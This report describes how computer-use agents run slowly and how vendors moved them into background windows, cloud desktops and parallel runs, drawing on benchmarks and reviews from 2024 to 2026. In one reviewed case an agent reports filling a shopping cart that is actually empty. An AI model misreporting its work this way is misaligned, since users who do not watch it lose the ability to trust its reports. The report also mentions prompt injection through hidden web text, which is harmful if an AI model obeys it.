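# Background and parallel execution as a response to slow computer-use agents

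## What makes a screen-operating agent slow, and what does running it in the background mean?

A computer-use agent, or GUI (graphical user interface) agent, is an AI system that operates software through the same windows and buttons a person uses, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Early examples were OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's computer use for Claude and Google's Project Mariner. Such an agent can in principle work in any application, including old or obscure ones that other software can't control directly. But early agents often needed minutes for jobs that take a person seconds. The companies that sell these agents have worked on making them faster. They have also moved the agents' work into background windows or cloud desktops (virtual computers in a data centre, each with its own screen), so that it doesn't get in the user's way, and sometimes run several agents at once.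 How much this helps depends on what makes the agent slow and whether the aim is to finish the task sooner or to free the user's time.

### The screenshot loop

A screen-operating agent works in a screenshot loop. It takes a screenshot and sends it to a model, usually a large one on a remote server, along with the user's instruction and the history so far. The model chooses an action, such as a click at a particular spot, and software on the computer carries it out. The agent then takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model marks the task complete or the agent reaches a limit on steps.

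Suppose an agent that performs one action per round has to register a visitor on an office's web form for a visit next month. It clicks the name field, types the name, clicks the date field, clicks the arrow to the next month, clicks the day, opens the drop-down list of departments, picks one and presses Submit. This takes eight rounds, plus a ninth call to the model to look at the confirmation page and stop.

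Suppose each decision takes the model five seconds, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic. *cua-speedrun*, a benchmark of agent speed by Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), found that the delay between sending an action and receiving the next screenshot is typically two to three seconds. Most of that delay is a fixed two-second pause that gives menus and dialogs time to appear. If the delay is 2.5 seconds, the form takes 65 seconds. A person who knows the form might need twenty, because they keep looking while their hand moves and do not reconsider the whole page after every click.

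The agent can save time by sending several actions at once. In *OSWorld-Human*, a study of where agents lose time, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) worked out that actions can safely be sent together if everything they need is visible in a single screenshot. On the visitor form, the agent can click the name field, type the name and click the date field in one round, but then it needs a new screenshot to see the calendar that has just opened. Clicking the arrow to the next month takes a second round. The agent can click the day and open the department list in a third, then choose the department and press Submit in a fourth. On the same assumptions, these four rounds and a final check take 35 seconds. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to one action per reply, its score did not change, but its mean time per task rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

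Grouping helps less in software that keeps opening new windows. Abhyankar and colleagues wrote out by hand the steps a person needs for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in real desktop applications. Grouping cut spreadsheet tasks from 13.6 steps to 5.9, but browser tasks only from 6.8 to 5.0.

### Where the seconds go

In 2025, model calls accounted for most of the time a screen-operating agent took. Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2, an open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks. Model calls for planning the next step and reflecting on the previous one took 75 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the application, while screenshots and actions took a few percent. Late steps in a long task could take three times as long as early ones because the agent sent its whole history of screenshots and plans with each request. The study also compared 16 agents with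 hand-written routes for the tasks, and even the leading ones took 1.4 to 2.7 times the steps required. One agent spent 12 minutes setting two paragraphs to double spacing, which the researchers say should take an ordinary user under 30 seconds.

Those figures are now out of date, but the proportions have changed less than the totals. GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting averages 89.5 seconds on the OSWorld tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues selected, and the model and the agent's processing still take 75.7 of those seconds, about 85 percent. The number of rounds has fallen, and Astra now gets through a task in about six, with about three actions in each.

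The number of rounds also explains why some changes meant to speed up an agent slow it down. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection to the desktop, which cut the delay between action and screenshot from seconds to milliseconds. Astra's tasks then took longer, averaging 99.0 seconds, because screenshots arrived before the application had updated. After opening a Save As dialog, the agent received a screenshot without the dialog and had to request a second one 5.8 seconds later. Reducing the model's reasoning can also add rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task on low effort and 268 on medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that did not work.

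Speed also varies between runs of the same task, perhaps by luck, because one run may find a shortcut that another misses. Astra succeeded in all five of its runs at cleaning up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. In one run, it entered separate formulas for successive rows and took 97.4 seconds. In another, it selected the whole column, entered one formula and finished in 40.3 seconds.

### Are agents still slow in late 2026?

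The best screen-operating agents are not slow on short desktop tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues report times of 89.5 seconds for Astra (low) and 85.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (low), against a published human reference of 111.94 seconds. The agents' scores, 90.8 and 87.6 percent, also exceed the human reference of 72.4. However, the agents worked on 50 tasks chosen to represent a pool of 295 that do not depend on live websites, while the human figure comes from the original 369. The results support the conclusion that the leading models have closed the gap of several minutes, but not that Astra is a fifth faster than a person.

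Most other models have not caught up. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, nearly matches Astra's score at its highest setting but takes 444 seconds per task. One configuration of GLM-5V Turbo, another open model, averages over twelve minutes and scores 57.8 percent.

Agents are also slow at tasks that take a person only a few seconds. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,910 small tasks, each involving a single web-page control such as a filter, date picker or slider. People needed 4.8 seconds on average, and the fastest agent configuration took 3.7 times as long as the human reference. These figures may overstate the gap, because the models predate Astra and Opus 5, and the human time is the shorter of two attempts by the same operator, so it probably reflects some practice. Some gap is still expected, because each round of the loop takes an agent several seconds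 however trivial the click, and a person can finish the whole task in about five.

Slowness is an even bigger problem when the screen changes on its own, because it may change while the model is still deciding, and the agent then clicks based on an outdated picture. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) treats this as several separate timing failures, which a single latency figure hides. In the games in *Realtime-Bench* (2026), people acted every 0.87 seconds and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, and people succeeded 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 31.7 percent for the best agent. On web tasks, the best agent succeeded more often than people, partly because agents absorb detailed instructions quickly while people may need time to understand unfamiliar rules.

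It is harder to judge whether agents are slower than people on long jobs. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of extended workflows, Astra (high) averages 914 seconds (about 15 minutes) and a mean score of 75.0 percent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash on high effort takes about 51 minutes and scores 60.2 percent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorts its tasks by the time a skilled person would need: under 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, or more than two hours. Astra therefore probably finishes many of them before a person would, although the human times are estimates and somebody has to find and complete whatever the agent left undone. *OS-Omni* (2026) suggests, without measuring it, that agents may also be faster than people at repetitive data entry.

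So "slow" now means something different for the leading agents. Fifteen minutes may be quick for the task but still far too long for a user to sit and watch.

### The screen is the slow route

Much of this delay disappears if the agent does not have to use the screen. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same 343 tasks both ways, averaging 141 seconds per task when it typed commands and ran scripts, and 622 seconds when it clicked through the applications. GPT-5.4 took 288 seconds per task using the screen. However, the screen agents had higher pass rates.

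Anthropic has built this preference into its product. According to its help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If there is none, it may work in a web browser. It operates the desktop by pointer and keyboard only when neither option works. Anthropic says that fetching Slack messages through the connector takes seconds, while navigating Slack on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. If the visitor form belongs to an in-house system with no connector, Claude has to use the browser or the desktop, which are slower.

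### Foreground, background, asynchronous, parallel

Suppose the agent has twelve visitors to register, and the user spends two minutes on the instructions and three checking the entries afterwards. At 65 seconds per visitor, the agent needs 13 minutes.

In foreground execution, the agent uses the screen, pointer and keyboard that the user needs, so the user has to wait or watch. In background execution, it works in a separate window or on a separate machine while the user does something else. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* describes a version that leaves the user's screen and cursor free. Phones usually tie a running app to the physical display, and *AOHP* (2026), a design for an agent-friendly phone system, avoids this by using virtual displays.

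In asynchronous execution, the user hands over the task, leaves, and gets a message when the agent has finished or needs an answer. In parallel execution, several agents work at the same time, on separate tasks or on parts of one. The terms can apply together. For example, if three agents work in three cloud desktops while their user is at lunch, they are running in the background, asynchronously and in parallel.

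| Mode | What the user does meanwhile | Time until the entries are in | User's own minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Watches, or waits for the screen | 13 min | Up to 18 |
| Background | Other work at the same computer | 13 min | 5, plus any glances |
| Asynchronous | Leaves until a message comes | 13 min, longer if the agent has to wait for an answer | 5, plus any answers |
| Parallel, three agents with four visitors each | Any of the above | About 4.5 min, if the site accepts three sessions | 5 or more, with three runs to check |

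The last two columns show wall-clock time, which runs from giving a task to getting its result, and attention time, which is the minutes a person spends instructing, watching, answering, checking and redoing. Moving the twelve registrations into the background reduces the user's attention time by up to 13 minutes but doesn't shorten the wall-clock time, because the model needs just as long for each decision. The work may even take slightly longer, since Claude generally waits while the user is typing when it runs in background windows on a Mac. Of the four modes, only parallel execution shortens the wall-clock time, and each agent is still as slow as before.

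The five minutes in the table are a best case. *Calm Agent* (2026), a design paper on background agents, observes that a person's main work and managing agents draw on the same limited attention, so every question and every glance at a progress window uses some of it. Interviews by Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, support this. The 12 participants, all daily users of AI agents at one large technology company, were software engineers, designers and researchers. Their tools ranged from coding agents and conversational assistants to image and video generators. Ten often watched the agent in case it went wrong, which felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work while they waited and found their attention scattered. One said a wait could last "within five seconds, or like an hour", which makes it hard to plan anything else. The sample is small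 and not typical of office workers, but the problem does not seem limited to programmers.

Users may want to watch an agent because it can make mistakes, such as picking the wrong month on a registration form. Live supervision means watching an agent while it works, with the power to stop or correct it, so the user can catch the wrong month before the agent presses Submit. After-the-fact review means checking the result and the trace (the record of the agent's plan, actions and screenshots) once the task has ended. By then, the registration with the wrong month has already gone through.

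## How did users react to slow agents from 2024 to 2026?

Most reviewers of screen-operating agents in these years called them slow. How much they minded depended largely on whether they could leave the agent to work unattended, which depended on how much they trusted it.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, tried Claude's computer use the week before Anthropic announced it in October 2024, and described the trial in *When you give a Claude a mouse*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He asked for a lesson plan on *The Great Gatsby*, with assignments tied to a US school standard, in one spreadsheet. Claude worked on a remote desktop. It downloaded the book, searched the web for lesson plans, filled in the spreadsheet and revised it against the standard. Mollick did not time the job. He walked away and checked back later because "the system is quite slow", and found a finished draft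 with no obvious errors. It felt to him like delegating a task rather than managing one.

A second test showed the risk of leaving an agent unattended. Mollick told Claude to win *Paperclip Clicker*, a browser game about making and selling paperclips. Claude played for nearly an hour and made over 100 moves without asking him a question. It also misread its own price experiment and kept the price too low, and Mollick had to step in several times before it corrected this. He worried that a single mistake like this could waste a lot of time when agents "aren't fast or cheap". As a remedy, Anthropic had suggested telling the model to take a screenshot after each step and check that the step had worked. But that adds work to every round of the screenshot loop, so a more careful agent is also likely to be slower.

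### Operator, January to June 2025

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month. *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes it as an agent that uses its own browser to carry out tasks on the web. The technology newsletter Platformer tried it the same afternoon and reported how long several tasks took in *OpenAI launches its agent*. Finding walking tours in London took about a minute. Mollick's lesson plan took about eight minutes, although the free version of ChatGPT did it just as well and more quickly. Checking the price of an Uber to the airport took five minutes, compared with ten seconds on the reviewer's phone. Putting six bananas, a 12-pack of seltzer and a package of raspberries into an online cart took 15 minutes.

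The model's speed explains only part of these times. Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's servers and had none of the reviewer's accounts or settings. To get the Uber price, the reviewer had to supply an email address, a phone number and a code from a text message, and Operator typed each one in. For the groceries, it started by searching shops in Des Moines, Iowa, although the reviewer was in San Francisco. The reviewer spent most of those minutes explaining and logging in, so the wait took up the reviewer's attention as well as time. The walking tours needed no account, and Platformer noted that it would have been easy to do something else while Operator worked.

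Rachel Metz, who reviewed Operator for Bloomberg, wrote that she "had to monitor it the entire time," as Futurism quotes her. Operator ordered her a lipstick and filled a cart with ice cream, according to TweakTown's *AI Agents like OpenAI's 'Operator' have a long way to go*, but it failed with spreadsheets and calendars. Metz was willing to watch it closely for a test, but she thought ordinary users would do the job themselves unless OpenAI and its rivals convinced them that agents could act alone. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that some other early users ran several tasks at once within days of the launch, but it judged Operator too error-prone for important work without constant supervision. The OSWorld benchmark supports that judgement. Platformer reported that Operator's model scored 38.1 percent, a little over half the human reference.

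In *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) reported a June test of OpenAI's Operator, after OpenAI had given it a newer model. He gave it a picture of a shopping list with 16 items. Operator read "Bananas (5)" as 15 bananas, left out Cheerios and added items he had not ticked. After corrections, it put 13 of the 16 items in the cart. A second attempt went worse because the site logged Operator out partway through. Filling the cart took more than 30 minutes and several interventions, while Lee ordered the same items himself in under four minutes. Anthropic's agent and Manus, an agent from a Chinese startup, did even worse than Operator. Lee expected developers to fix the slowness and the mistakes, but he doubted that people would want to shop through an agent.

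### ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's reply, July 2025

OpenAI folded Operator into a new product, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July 2025, and responded to the complaint about speed before the reviews came out. Yash Kumar, the product lead, and Isa Fulford, the research lead, briefed The Verge the day before the launch. Kumar said the team cared more about "optimizing for hard tasks" than about latency, and that users were not meant to sit and watch the agent work. Fulford said even a run of 15 or 30 minutes was "quite a big speed-up" over doing the task by hand. A user could "kick something off in the background and then come back to it". The team treated long runs as a strength, and in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Fulford and two colleagues discussed tasks lasting up to an hour.

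The Verge then tested the agent on one of OpenAI's example tasks in the product, which was to find five vintage-style lamps on Etsy for under $200 each and add them to the cart. The agent took 50 minutes. It reported that the reviewer's cart now held five lamps worth about $825, but the cart was empty. The agent had no access to the reviewer's Etsy account and may have filled a cart on its own virtual computer. This is a silent miscompletion, in which the agent reports success although the result is wrong. The reviewer discovered the failure only by opening Etsy. A user who had followed OpenAI's advice and left the agent alone would have returned to a false report of success.

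The reviewer did leave the agent alone on another task, a search for flowers to send to a friend in Colorado, and joined a call. When the reviewer returned to the tab, the conversation had disappeared. A second request produced a useful list of four options almost at once, but the agent would not place the order.

A reviewer at MacStories, a site about Apple products, had a much better experience with an equally slow agent. In *Some Early Tests and Notes on ChatGPT Agent*, he describes asking it to go through hundreds of issues of the site's newsletter, pick out everything he had written and suggest follow-up stories. After he logged in to the site, the agent worked for an hour without interrupting him and got through 33 issues. After three one-hour sessions it had covered 50 by his count, and further requests returned an error. He admitted that a regular model reading the newsletter's feed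 would have been faster, but he called the output outstanding.

He also asked for a database of bookings for a summer trip. He took over the browser twice at the beginning, to log in and to open a menu that the agent could not find, and then left. An hour later the database had five entries. He thought that was not much for an hour, but was impressed that it worked on the first try.

### Did users really not need to watch?

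OpenAI's reply made one claim about speed and another about attention. The speed claim is plausible for long reading jobs. *Vibe Check*, a review by Every, which makes an email product, reports that ChatGPT agent went through 1,300 emails and many posts and wrote a 2,000-word report on customers' complaints in about 15 minutes. Android Authority's *Welcome to dystopia* (2025) describes an agent searching more than a hundred Facebook listings for a used Honda Fit and compiling a table. The reviewer thought he could probably read each listing faster than the agent did, but estimated that compiling the same table would have taken him at least a couple of hours. Both estimates can be right only if most of the human work is recording the details. He didn't give the agent's total time.

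However, The Verge concluded that a person could do many everyday consumer tasks much faster than the agent, and other reviewers' tests support this. In Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT Agent to order a pizza to my house*, the agent got stuck on cookie notices and menus, at one point chose a kebab van as the best pizza place, and took a long time to reach the checkout. Errands were not always slow, since the agent filled a Walmart cart with pizza ingredients in four minutes in Android Authority's test. Kumar's defence that the team had built the agent for hard tasks is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's own launch examples, which included buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast.

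Fulford defended the slowness differently when she showed Wired a cupcake order that had taken the agent almost an hour. She said this was easier than ordering them herself "because I didn't want to do it", as Landymore reports in *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food*. On this view, an agent can be far slower than its user and still be worth having if it takes little of the user's attention. The hour still costs OpenAI money, though. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos* says this kind of long reasoning is among the most expensive computing the company sells.

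How much attention the agent needed depended on the task. The newsletter search needed only a login at the start, but many other tasks required the user to return partway through. ChatGPT agent asked permission before any consequential action, and Landymore argued that users therefore could not walk away from anything important. OpenAI's Watch Mode safeguard required users to keep the agent's tab open on some categories of website. Android Authority's reviewer had to solve an anti-bot check before the agent could begin shopping and another at the checkout. During the car search he entered a two-factor code, and he repeatedly had to break the agent out of loops. Lag between the agent's actions and the screen made some of this worse. When a page was slow to respond, the agent clicked the back button again, landed on the homepage and restarted the search, which wasted several minutes.

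Lee (2025) repeated his grocery test the day after the launch and called the improvement dramatic in *ChatGPT Agent*. The agent transcribed 15 of the 16 items and found the right shop. It stopped after six minutes because a safety monitor had blocked the shop's login page as irrelevant to his request. Lee told the agent to let him log in, entered his password, and the order went through. The monitor was meant to protect users if a malicious page misled the agent, but here it meant that Lee had to return to the screen.

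Lee no longer emphasized how long the agent took. He objected that it wasn't reliable enough for him to trust, and that an agent which frequently does the wrong thing is "often worse than useless". He added that even a flawless agent would not know which peanut butter he prefers. OpenAI's own figures show why a user would want to check the work. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* reports that, on an internal benchmark of knowledge work, expert judges rated the agent's output as equal to or better than a person's in roughly half the cases, and worse in the rest.

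### The products of 2026

The next generation of products was designed to work in the background. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) invites users to assign a task from their phone, do something else and open the finished work later. Anthropic also warned that complex tasks sometimes need a second try.

The first reviews of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, came out in January, before it could operate the whole desktop. In WIRED's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork Is an AI Agent That Actually Works*, a reviewer who had tested many agents that barely worked was pleasantly surprised. Cowork sorted the screenshots on the reviewer's desktop into monthly folders in about a minute, by running commands on the files instead of dragging icons. It failed several times to archive promotional emails in the browser, but correctly deleted a thousand of them when asked to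 do that instead. The reviewer hardly mentioned speed and was mainly concerned about security, since text hidden in a web page can contain instructions that divert an agent from its task.

Safeguards against such attacks also annoyed users. Tech Brew's *Thanks to Claude Cowork, I’m finally at inbox zero* (2026) concluded that Cowork was a nice collaborator but not worth $100 a month, partly because it asked for permission at nearly every step. The reviewer understood why but still found the requests cumbersome. Requests this frequent keep the user at the screen, however fast the agent works.

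In March, Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets people send tasks to Cowork from a phone. In MacStories' *Hands-On with Claude Dispatch for Cowork*, the reviewer found Dispatch so slow that he accidentally started parallel execution, sending several requests before he realised Claude was already working on all of them. Each task had about a 50/50 chance of succeeding, which he thought too low to rely on away from his desk. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s Claude can now control your Mac* presents this as a finding about Claude's computer use. But the MacStories test took place the week before Anthropic gave Claude control of the Mac's screen, so it is evidence about Dispatch and its connections to other services, and offers little evidence about clicking and typing.

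When screen control arrived, Gruber (2026), author of the Apple blog Daring Fireball, wrote that people would be "nuts" to try it on the Mac where they keep their own documents. He hadn't tried it, and he admitted he had thought the same about other new AI features before using them, so his reaction is evidence of distrust rather than of any fault in the product.

*I used Claude's new Dispatch feature for a month* (Gioino, 2026) describes a longer trial by a news editor at Fortune. She used Dispatch to prepare for a meeting while lunch ran over, to find lost files and to compile receipts. She wrote that its appeal was that it worked while she did something else, rather than that it gave instant answers. She also recalled taking seconds to find a file in her downloads folder that Dispatch had struggled with. It unsettled her to leave a laptop on and unlocked at the office all the time, and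 Fortune's IT department insisted that she use a test machine. Her article deserves some caution, because much of it lists uses that Anthropic recommends, and Fortune discloses that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for it.

The warmest response went to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that in April gained the ability to operate Mac applications. The headline of MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* calls the feature the best the reviewer had ever tested. Codex works in the background with its own cursors and leaves the user's windows where they are. The reviewer had previewed Sky, the app on which OpenAI built the feature, so they had more experience with it and perhaps more goodwill toward it than most. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* promotes running several agents in parallel on one Mac. But OpenAI's *Computer Use* advises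 users to "stay present for sensitive flows" and to avoid tasks involving secrets unless they can approve each step. Kumar had said in 2025 that users need not watch, but by 2026 OpenAI had attached conditions to that message.

Google's Gemini on Android phones is the clearest example of how reviewers came to excuse slowness. For *Gemini task automation is slow, clunky, and super impressive*, Johnson (2026) tested it for the Verge over five days on two phones. Gemini took about nine minutes to order a chicken teriyaki dinner. Booking an Uber to the airport took about three minutes, after Gemini had looked up her flight and she had confirmed a departure time. She called Gemini much slower than almost anyone using their own phone, and found it "excruciating" to watch it search a menu for a side of greens that was already on the screen.

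But she didn't have to watch, because Gemini runs in the background by default and stops before the final confirmation so that the user can check the order. It needed very few corrections. When a task failed, it was usually over something like a location permission in the first minute or two, when the user is probably still nearby, and she could fix the problem and restart. Even so, Google's announcement includes the footnote "Supervise closely, interrupt when needed".

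Google also brought Gemini to the Mac, where its Spark agent can sort PDFs into folders or build a budget spreadsheet from saved invoices. MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026) describes these functions as Google announced them and includes no tests.

Reviewers still complained about speed in 2026, but more mildly, and they devoted more of their reviews to permissions, privacy and failed tasks. Metz had already voiced distrust in Operator's first days. Running agents in the background helped reviewers tolerate slowness but gave them no new reason to trust the agents.

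### Who the reviewers were

Almost all of this evidence comes from journalists who tried a product within days of its release. They usually ran each task once, although the same agent can take twice as long on one run as on another. They tended to pick shopping and travel tasks, which make good stories but which people already do quickly on a phone. The companies suggested some of the tasks. Few reviewers timed themselves doing the same task, and none recorded how much of their own time the agent took up.

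Reviewers also had a professional reason to watch the agent work, since walking away would have left them with less to write about. Their reviews therefore probably exaggerate how irritating a slow agent is to someone with other work to do. They may also understate the effort of using one regularly, since the novelty had not worn off and few reviewers depended on the result. The 2026 reviews came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the models that now match people's speed on short desktop tasks, so they describe slower agents.

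### How many people kept using them

Public usage figures are weak evidence of whether ordinary subscribers shared the reviewers' doubts. About six months after ChatGPT agent's launch, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the agent had peaked at four million weekly paying users and fallen below one million a few months later. The peak was about 11 percent of the 35 million people who then paid for ChatGPT. OpenAI had hoped that 10 percent of all weekly ChatGPT users would use the agent. At the time, ChatGPT had 680 million weekly users, most of them not paying.

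The numbers of agent users come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* repeats them without independent confirmation. They are credible enough to suggest a steep fall, but they don't explain it. The Information's source said that people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent in a browser. The Decoder added that speed, reliability and security problems had not helped, and its later article, *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop*, blamed reliability. Another possible cause is the $20 plan's limit of 40 agent messages a month, which left little room for a daily habit.

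Use of agents in general has since grown quickly. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI executives put Codex at 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026 and roughly 8 million by mid-July. The Next Web cautions that OpenAI's usage figures are unaudited company estimates. More than a million of those users use Codex for work other than software development. The counts do not separate users who let Codex operate their screen from those who only have it write code or edit files.

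## How can an agent work on screen without taking over the user's computer?

An agent working in the foreground shuts the user out because an ordinary desktop has only one pointer and one window that receives typing. Some companies avoid this by giving the agent its own cloud desktop. Others keep the agent on the user's machine and let it work in background windows, sending clicks to an application without moving the user's pointer. The choice affects whose logins the agent uses, which files it can reach and whether the work continues after the user closes the laptop.

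### Project Mariner moves out of the user's browser

Google's Project Mariner began in December 2024 as a Chrome extension that operated the tester's own browser. Testers at first loved watching the agent click and type, but soon they were asking, "Can I please use my browser again?", according to Jaclyn Konzelmann, who was responsible for the project at Google Labs. She was speaking on *Google I/O Afterparty*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode recorded a week after Google's May 2025 conference.

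At the conference, Google relaunched Mariner as a web app. The user typed a task, and Mariner carried it out on virtual machines, which are software versions of a computer running on a company's servers. A subscriber could run up to ten tasks at once if Google had the capacity, according to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*. Konzelmann described coming back from an errand, entering three tasks and returning to the document she had been working on.

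On a virtual machine, however, the agent could no longer see what the user was looking at, so Google added a companion extension that could see the user's open tabs. A user with a chicken recipe open could select that tab and ask Mariner to put the ingredients in an Instacart cart, and Mariner would open the recipe's address on the virtual machine. Mariner received the address without the user's browsing session, so if the page required a login, the user would presumably have had to log in again there.

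### How a cloud desktop works

Inside a cloud desktop, the agent still works in the foreground. It moves the only pointer and types into the active window, as it would on a laptop, but nobody else needs that desktop. *Computer-Use 2.0* (Bonacci, DuPont and Wendt, 2026) describes one agent in one isolated desktop as the common design for roughly two years, until April 2026. All three authors work at Cua, which makes software for running such agents.

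Vendors differ in how much of a computer they provide. Operator had only a remote browser. ChatGPT agent had a virtual computer with a visual browser, a simpler text browser and a terminal for typed commands, all sharing the same files. In OpenAI's example, the agent downloads a file from a web page, changes it with a command and views the result in the visual browser. The agent could therefore skip the slow screenshot loop whenever a command was enough.

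OpenAI did not explain in its launch announcements how its virtual computers start, but companies that supply machines for agents describe the process. While the agent waits, a server has to fetch a disk image, which holds the operating system and its applications, and then boot the machine. Cua shortens the wait with a warm pool, a small group of machines that have already booted. When an agent needs one, the pool reserves it and returns the connection details. It restarts the machine in a clean state after the agent finishes. Bonacci and colleagues built their pools for training and testing models, where an expensive graphics processor would otherwise sit idle while a desktop boots.

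Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) offers businesses a similar arrangement by letting software agents use Cloud PCs, the Windows computers that employees already use over the internet. An employee normally has their own Cloud PC, but agents share a pool assigned to a team or type of work. An agent checks out a machine for one task and then returns it. Administrators can keep some machines ready in advance or schedule them for the hours when agents will need them.

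A machine that restarts clean after every job would also lose the user's logins. Consumer products therefore have to save the browser's cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a returning visitor, and restore them for the next task. ChatGPT agent kept cookies between sessions for as long as each website's policy allowed.

A cloud desktop has no monitor, but it still draws a screen, which the agent captures in screenshots. To let the user watch, the company running the desktop has to send the picture over the network. The open-source Hermes Agent does this with VNC, a long-established way to send one computer's screen to another and send pointer and keyboard input back. Nous Research's documentation for Hermes Agent describes a Linux desktop that appears inside the user's app, where the user can take over to log in or enter a security code.

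Microsoft streams the Cloud PC's screen to the user through a gateway in its own cloud. The Cloud PC and the user's device both make outgoing connections to this gateway, and neither accepts connections from the open internet, so an attacker has no open port on the Cloud PC to connect to. A poor connection worsens the user's view and makes it harder for them to take over from the agent, but it doesn't slow the agent.

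Mariner showed a live view of the website along with a written list of steps. ChatGPT agent displayed a running narration of its actions.

Operator, Mariner and ChatGPT agent all let the user take control of the remote browser, and prompted the user to do so when a site required a password. OpenAI's agents took no screenshots while the user was in control, so the password never reached the model. Afterwards, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped, but according to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT agent sometimes had to set up the run again or ask the user a second time.

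The desktop runs on the company's servers, so the user's computer can be off. If the agent needs an answer while the user is away, it has to wait. Mariner paused such a task and listed it under "Needs attention", where the user could reply to let it continue. ChatGPT agent sent a notification to the user's phone when it finished. A user who lost patience could ask it for a progress summary, or stop it and keep the partial results.

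ChatGPT agent returned its results in the conversation, sometimes as a spreadsheet or slides. Mariner moved finished tasks to a list, each with a link to its result and a playback of every step. Google added the step-by-step record early on, but Konzelmann said it could get quite long and testers wanted a short summary to check the work.

### What became of Mariner and ChatGPT agent

Neither product survives under its original name. Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026) reported that Mariner's web page gave 4 May 2026 as its shutdown date. Google had moved staff off the project in March, according to a WIRED report cited in Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026). Google said that most of Mariner's features would go into Gemini Agent and the Gemini API, which other companies use to build on Google's models.

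Android Authority blamed the heavy computing needs of agents that read screenshots, and the growing popularity of tools such as Claude Code that work directly on files and code. These explanations are the outlet's, not Google's. They are consistent with the shift towards methods that are faster than working through the screen, but they don't show that virtual machines themselves were the problem.

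OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent too, and now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which it introduced on 9 July 2026 according to its release notes. ChatGPT Work has a cloud browser that does much of what Operator did, and it can keep working after the user closes the app or turns off the computer. In an earlier version of its help page, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI told users to keep to public websites that did not require a login or payment. It later added a way to sign in, which MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes. A separate model checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing, and the agent pauses. The user then types the password into a secure form that sends it straight to the cloud browser without showing it to the agent.

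### Clicking without moving the pointer

Konzelmann also predicted a middle option between the user's browser and a virtual machine, with the agent working in the background on the user's own device. On 16 April 2026, OpenAI released a version of this for the Mac that lets Codex control applications in background windows.

Clicking a button without disturbing the user is technically difficult on macOS. When a person clicks a button in a window behind others, the pointer is already on the button, the window comes to the front, and whatever the person types next goes to that window. A background agent needs to press the button without moving the user's pointer, bringing the window forward, or redirecting the user's typing.

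OpenAI did not publish its method for Codex. Engineers at Cua had tried something similar months earlier and given up, but after the Codex announcement they worked out their own method in a few days. *Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026) explains it in detail. Codex may work differently, but any agent on a Mac has to solve the same problems.

The agent first has to see the window. A screenshot of the whole screen would show whatever the user has in front, so Cua's software captures only the target window, even when other windows cover it. It also reads the application's accessibility tree, which lists the window's buttons, fields and menus with their labels. Operating systems provide accessibility interfaces for tools such as screen readers, which describe programs to blind users. The agent gets the tree and the picture together, and uses the tree to find what it can press. The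 picture helps when two buttons have the same label or a button has none.

The agent's easiest way to act is to use the same interface to tell the application to carry out a button's own press action. This requires no pointer or screen position, so it works in a hidden window. On the visitor registration form, the agent could press Submit this way while the user writes an email in a window covering the form.

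Some parts of an application, such as a drawing area, don't appear in the tree, so the agent has to click at a position. Bonacci describes three obvious ways to do this, all with problems. The simplest is to insert a click into the stream of events from the physical mouse, but macOS then moves the pointer to that spot. Sending the click only to the target application leaves the pointer alone. This worked everywhere except in Chrome, which ignored the click because it lacked some details of a real mouse click. Bringing the window to the front, clicking and switching back did work, but it interrupts the user's typing and can move the whole display to another virtual desktop.

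The method that worked for Bonacci starts with a technique from yabai, an open-source program for arranging windows, that makes an application behave as if it were active without bringing its window forward. It then sends the click through SkyLight, an undocumented Apple framework that macOS uses to manage windows. Chrome accepts clicks sent this way. Bonacci says he doesn't fully understand why, but guesses that SkyLight marks them as trustworthy. Even then, Chrome blocked some actions, such as playing a video, unless it had recently registered a genuine click. So the software first clicks at a point outside every window, which has no effect except to satisfy that check, and sends the intended click a few milliseconds later.

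Typing was simpler, because macOS lets a program send keystrokes to one application. Slack, Notion and many other applications built on the same browser technology as Chrome stop updating their accessibility trees when another window covers them. Cua's software uses another private Apple function to keep the trees current.
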